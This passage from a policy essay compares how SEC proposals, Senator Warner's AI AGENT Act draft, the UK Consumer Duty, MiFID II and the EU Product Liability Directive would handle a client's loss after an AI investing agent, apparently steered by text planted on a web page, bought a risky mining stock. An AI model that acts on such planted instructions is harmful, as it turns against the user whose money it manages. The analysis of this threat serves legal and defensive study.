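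The SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) would have required a firm to test such software for conflicts before launching or materially changing it, and periodically afterwards. If the firm found that the software put the firm's interests ahead of investors', it would have had to promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. For example, if an agent gave extra weight to funds whose managers paid the firm, the firm could have stopped taking the payments, or kept them and made sure they no longer affected the agent's recommendations.

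The proposal would not have covered the mining stock. It counted something as a conflict only if the software took into account an interest of the firm or of a person associated with it, and the stock's owner had no association with the firm. The firm could have run every required test, found that its own revenue had no effect on the agent's choices, and been in full compliance when the agent bought the stock.

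The proposal might still have protected the client by accident. The SEC acknowledged that a large language model may weigh millions of data points and that a firm may not know what is in the model's training data. A firm that could not identify all the conflicts in such a model probably could not have used it with investors, unless it added features that explained the model's outputs or limited its use. Under a strict reading, the client's firm might never have launched its agent. The client would then have kept his $60,000 but missed any benefits the agent gave him.

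Most of the financial industry opposed the proposal. Thirteen trade groups called it "outright hostile" to technology and predicted that it would be a de facto ban (Hilton, 2023, *Industry accuses SEC of ‘outright hostile’ regulatory approach to technology*). In a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, they argued that existing rules already made firms deal with conflicts and questioned whether the SEC had the authority to adopt the rule. Consumer advocates supported the proposal, as InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* reported, but they were heavily outnumbered.

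PLANADVISER's *Does Anyone Support the Predictive Analytics Rule?* identified two main complaints, that the rule covered too much technology and that it required firms to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest. The first complaint was fair. The rule covered any method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs" investment behaviour or outcomes, and the SEC gave financial models in spreadsheets as an example. The second is less convincing, because the duty applied only when a firm's software actually put the firm's interests ahead of its investors', and it is hard to see why a firm should be free to keep using such software.

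The SEC withdrew the proposal on 17 June 2025, along with 13 others. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), any future rule would need a new proposal. Two of the other withdrawn proposals might have done more to prevent manipulation by outsiders. One would have required advisers to adopt written policies against cybersecurity risks. The other would have required them to vet and monitor the companies they outsourced important functions to, which might have included a model's developer.

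In their June letter on agentic trading, Foster and Sherman (2026) encouraged the SEC to revisit the issue. They wrote that the 2023 proposal offered insight into bias and conflicts that may be inherent in a model's design. They also worried that agents trained on similar data could trade alike and make markets more volatile.

The SEC could not adapt its 2023 proposal to outsiders just by widening the definition of a conflict to include anyone's interest. Almost everything an agent reads about an investment, including a fund's own brochure, comes from someone with a stake in it. A firm could not neutralise all of that influence without stopping the agent from reading. The firm can limit what the agent buys, but the proposal did not require such limits.

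### The AI AGENT Act

A bill in the US Senate would put duties on AI agents themselves and, through them, on the companies that provide the agents. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. It went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) and does not seem to have moved since.

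The bill is mostly about competition. It would require large online platforms to admit users' own agents, so an Amazon shopper, for instance, could use her own agent instead of Amazon's. In return, agents would have what a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) calls "fiduciary-like legal obligations". Their providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, which could remove them from the register or seek penalties.

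The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would forbid an agent from managing a user's accounts in a way that benefits the agent at the user's expense. It would also forbid actions that "will result in any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user" or that go against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent would have to act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person. No contract, terms of service or consent could waive these duties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes much the same duties in the bill as introduced.

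This rule fits the mining case much better than the SEC's proposal does, because it applies regardless of who gained from the harm. The harm only has to be foreseeable, as it was in this case. The rule would cover deception as well as hijacking if a prudent person would have checked the false report.

Read literally, the ban on foreseeable harm is too broad for investing. Anyone can foresee that shares may fall, so an agent that bought a sensible fund might break the rule whenever the market dropped. The ban could also conflict with the duty to follow directions. If the retiree told her agent to gamble $1,000 on small mining stocks, the agent might breach the ban by obeying, even with her consent, and breach the duty to follow directions by refusing. Judges would probably read the ban as covering only unreasonable risks, but the drafters could have written that limit into the rule.

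The provider's obligation is lighter than the agent's. The provider would have to take "reasonable measures" to make its agents comply, and the draft holds it responsible for their violations only if they form a pattern or practice. A single purchase of the mining stock would probably not qualify, but violations by 500 clients' agents misled by the same page might. In that case, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine.

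The draft bill lists personal finance among the services it covers, but a platform counts as large only if it has more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Robinhood has roughly 29 million, so it would not have to admit outside agents. An agent that only traded at Robinhood might owe the retiree no duties under the bill. An agent that also shopped for her on a large platform might still owe her those duties when it traded at Robinhood, because the bill mentions "financial accounts" without limiting where they are held.

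A user who runs an agent for herself also counts as a provider. If the retiree assembled her own agent and sent it to a large platform, she would have to register with the FTC and would be responsible for keeping the agent loyal to herself.

The client with the mining stock would gain records but no clear way to recover his money. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request. The records would show the $120,000 order but not necessarily the web page that prompted it. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft bill gives them no right to sue. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority or resolve the problem of prompt injection. It also warns that forcing platforms to admit agents could give attackers more ways in.

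The draft would set up a working group, including the SEC's chairman, to propose ways of preventing harm when agents act because of "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group would deal with harm to businesses and the government, but consumers are not mentioned.

In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Rutgers law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that anyone can yet verify that an agent is faithful, partly because models do not reliably explain why they acted. Goodman also fears that the FTC has become less independent because the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire its commissioners. Verification is less of a problem for manipulation than for hidden bias, because an expert can replay a session without the planted text and need not trust the model's explanation.

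Another bill may follow. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, used a hearing on 30 September to promote legislation that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The White House and much of his party disagree with him. Agents attacking other people's computers are a different problem from outsiders turning an agent against its own user, but a broad enough liability rule could cover both.

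### The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty

British financial firms already have a duty to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. It is part of the Consumer Duty, which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator of financial firms' conduct, has applied since July 2023. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for these customers, which also includes acting in good faith and helping them pursue their financial objectives.

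A firm can cause harm by failing to act. In one example from the FCA's guidance, which is close to the mining case, customers fall victim to scams because a firm has inadequate systems for detecting them or has not tested its warnings properly. The firm may have breached the Duty even though the scammer is an outsider and the firm gains nothing.

The Duty also avoids the worst problem with the wording of the US bill. The FCA measures a firm against what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same business. A firm does not have to protect customers from risks inherent in a product if it reasonably believes that the customers understood and accepted those risks. This exception covers an ordinary fall in the stock market, but it is much harder to apply to a stranger's control over what an agent buys, unless the firm had explained that risk unusually well.

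If the adviser in the mining case were British, it would have to take the risk of manipulation into account when designing the agent, monitor what happened to its customers, and act when it found harm. If its failings had contributed to the client's loss, it would have to put things right, which could include compensating him.

The UK's Consumer Duty differs most from US law in how it treats brokers. Unlike Reg BI, which applies only when a broker makes a recommendation, it also covers brokers that only carry out orders. If a British broker let customers connect outside agents, it would have to consider how that service could foreseeably hurt those customers. It would not be responsible for the outside agent's advice, but it might need to warn customers about manipulation or cap the size of an agent's orders.

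A customer cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, although she can sue under some older FCA rules, including those on suitability. She can also complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and the decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it. A loss of $60,000 is well within its award limit. For someone with a moderate loss, the ombudsman is probably more useful than a stricter duty that she would need a lawyer to enforce.

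The Duty covers only firms that carry on regulated business. It does not cover the developer of a general assistant unless the assistant's financial advice requires FCA authorisation, so a version of the American argument over who counts as an adviser arises in Britain too.

The FCA has preferred to apply its existing rules to AI rather than write new ones. In January 2026 it opened a review, led by Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, including agents that act for consumers. The review was due to report to the FCA's board that summer. Also in January, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised regulators for waiting to see what happened. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and which managers are accountable for it.

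### The European Union

EU law separates the duties of investment firms from the liability of manufacturers, and the client in the mining case could be covered by neither.

The MiFID II directive requires investment firms to act in their clients' best interests and to assess suitability when they give advice or manage a portfolio. A regulation made under the directive provides that using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for that assessment. The firm in the mining case therefore could not blame its agent for putting 30 per cent of the client's savings into one stock.

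In May 2024, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a statement on AI in retail investment services. It confirmed that these duties apply in full when a firm uses AI, whether the firm built the system, bought it, or has staff who use a public chatbot. Managers remain responsible for decisions that software makes. ESMA wanted firms to test their systems before and after launch, check the quality of the data, and keep records of how they use AI.

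ESMA worried mainly about invented or unreliable output, opaque reasoning, poor data, and staff who trust the software too much. Like FINRA's list, these risks mostly involve AI that goes wrong without outside manipulation. But a firm that properly followed the advice on data would have to check where its agent gets its information, and an unvetted web page would be a poor source. Whether a client can sue for a breach of these duties depends largely on national law.

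The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. American courts are still debating whether software is one. Under the directive, a person harmed by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and it can presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

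Under the directive, weak cybersecurity can also make a product defective. If a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce the maker's liability. The preamble gives the example of someone exploiting a security flaw, which closely resembles prompt injection.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage, and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial losses. If planted text made the agent delete the client's family photographs, he might have a claim for the cost of restoring them, but not for the $60,000. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove.

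| Rule | Could it cover harm that an outsider caused? | Could it cover the developer of a general assistant? | Could the client recover his $60,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC proposal of 2023 (withdrawn) | No, only the firm's own interests count | Only if it is a broker or adviser | Not under the proposal |
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable | Yes, if its agent deals with a large platform | Only if the FTC obtained it for him |
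| UK Consumer Duty | Yes, if the harm was foreseeable | Only if its service is regulated | Yes, through the ombudsman |
| MiFID II | Yes, if the advice was careless or unsuitable | Only if it is an investment firm | Depends on national law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if the product was defective | Yes | No |

### Should AI providers be fiduciaries?

Some scholars would make technology companies fiduciaries whether or not financial law covers them. The idea began with personal data. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies such as Google and Facebook resemble doctors and lawyers because people have to trust them with sensitive information and cannot easily check what they do with it. He therefore wanted these companies to owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower ones than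 a doctor owes.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen opposed making technology companies fiduciaries for their users. Directors of most large American technology companies, they noted, already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. They argued that a company that makes money by selling users' attention to advertisers cannot be loyal to both its shareholders and its users, so courts would either ignore the duty to users or reduce it to a ban on the worst abuses. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from changing the business model itself or breaking up dominant companies.

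Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. That is a good answer to the formal conflict between the two duties, but it does less to reduce the incentive to favor shareholders, because a company can obey a vague duty in many ways and will tend to choose the cheapest.

This debate matters for agents mainly when the provider has something to sell. A company that charges the retiree $30 a month and takes no money from sellers has much less reason to betray her than one that earns its money from advertising. Neither company wants a stranger to hijack her agent. A weaker conflict with shareholders remains, because safeguards cost money and cautious agents may attract fewer customers, but this conflict concerns how much care the company takes. The duty of care in Balkin's proposal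 would therefore help her more than the duty of loyalty.

Andrew Lo, who directs MIT's Laboratory for Financial Engineering, told CNBC that AI already has the knowledge to replace human advisers but lacks the fiduciary duty, according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. He thinks a duty to put clients first has "no teeth" without personal liability. A human adviser who betrays a client can be sued, fined or barred from the profession, but software cannot be penalized in the same way.

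Lo is right about the software, but the duty would fall on a company, which can lose money or its registration. The main weakness is that the company might be punished without any particular person there suffering. Britain partly addresses this by requiring financial firms to name senior managers who are responsible for each part of the business. The FCA can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A manager who could lose her career over an agent with no limit on its purchases would probably ask for a limit before signing it off.

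Personal consequences also deter greed better than they prevent mistakes. GW & Wade's staff could have lost their jobs, but they still wired a client's money to an impostor three times. The threat of personal consequences helps against manipulation only if the people who decide on the safeguards feel it well before an attack.

Jacob Erickson of Vassar College makes a broader proposal in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), which bases the duty on the relationship that a product's design invites. Under this proposal, a company that builds an assistant that talks like a trusted adviser, seems attentive and appears to know its subject should have an adviser's responsibilities. Balkin's version instead bases the duty on the power that comes from holding people's data.

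An assistant with a fiduciary duty would have to act in the user's best interest, disclose conflicts of interest or decline to answer because of them, protect what the user tells it, and admit when it is unsure. Erickson expects companies to object that a tool cannot be a fiduciary, and replies that the duty can fall on the companies that design and deploy it. Erickson also rejects the complaint that this is impractical, since doctors and lawyers manage to meet such duties. Erickson takes the risk of an overbearing agent more seriously, and leaves open which harms an agent should prevent.

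The proposal's main advantage is that it would cover more developers. According to IBTimes UK, an Intuit Credit Karma poll found that 66 per cent of Americans who had used generative AI had asked it for financial advice. Most of them were probably using general assistants, whose developers may not count as investment advisers. Under Erickson's test, many of those developers would owe a duty without a long argument about whether a subscription fee is compensation for advice. Genasci Smith and colleagues would similarly impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers of consumer agents, especially in fields such as finance and healthcare.

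But Erickson defines loyalty mainly as avoiding self-dealing, and accepts that a fiduciary can make honest mistakes. A company whose agent had bought the mining stock could call the purchase an honest mistake. The test also gives strange results. A friendly assistant that chats about the retiree's grandchildren would owe her a duty, while a silent program that trades her whole account might not, even though it could lose her more money. A company could also escape the duty by making its agent less friendly.

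### The case for keeping existing law

The best argument against a new rule is that the current standard of reasonable care already leads to the sensible conclusion that the firm in the mining case was careless. The standard can also tighten as defences improve, without another vote in Congress or at the SEC. The new proposals mostly restate the same idea. The "ordinarily prudent person" in Warner's draft, for example, is very close to the reasonable adviser of existing law.

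A law written for AI must also define what it covers, and recent attempts are not encouraging. The SEC's proposal would have covered spreadsheets, and Warner's draft covers a retiree who runs her own agent but may leave out agents that trade only at Robinhood. Such errors are easy to make when a technology is changing quickly. They would matter less if a regulator could correct them through guidance, as the SEC and FINRA can under existing rules.

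New duties could also conflict with old ones. Advisers can currently keep many conflicts of interest if the client gives informed consent, but Warner's draft would forbid an agent to benefit at the user's expense even with consent. A firm could satisfy the SEC and still face FTC action over the same trade. It would be strange for the law to let a human adviser accept a payment from a fund manager with the client's consent but forbid it when the adviser uses an agent, although some people would welcome the stricter rule.

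Finally, American courts have hardly had a chance to fail, so nobody knows whether judges and arbitrators would apply the old duties badly.

However, some customers will lose money during the wait. Existing law is also much weaker on coverage and compensation than on the standard of care. A customer who connects a general assistant to her account may have no adviser, and a client who does have an adviser cannot sue for damages under the Advisers Act.

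Lawmakers could fix both problems without creating a new kind of fiduciary. The SEC could state when the developer of a general assistant becomes an adviser, for example when it offers a ready-made connection to brokerage accounts and lets its assistant choose the investments. Congress could let clients sue for damages under the Advisers Act, or create a free complaints service like the British ombudsman. Neither change would need a definition of AI, and a damages claim would equally help a client whose human adviser bought the mining stock after reading the same page.

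For a broker that only supplies the connection, the British approach is more useful than a fiduciary label. It would be unfair to make Robinhood answer for the judgement of an agent it did not choose. But Robinhood designed the account, knows that outsiders can manipulate agents, and could cap an agent's orders or warn customers about planted text at little cost. A duty to avoid foreseeable harm would require it to consider those steps even if it never recommended a stock.
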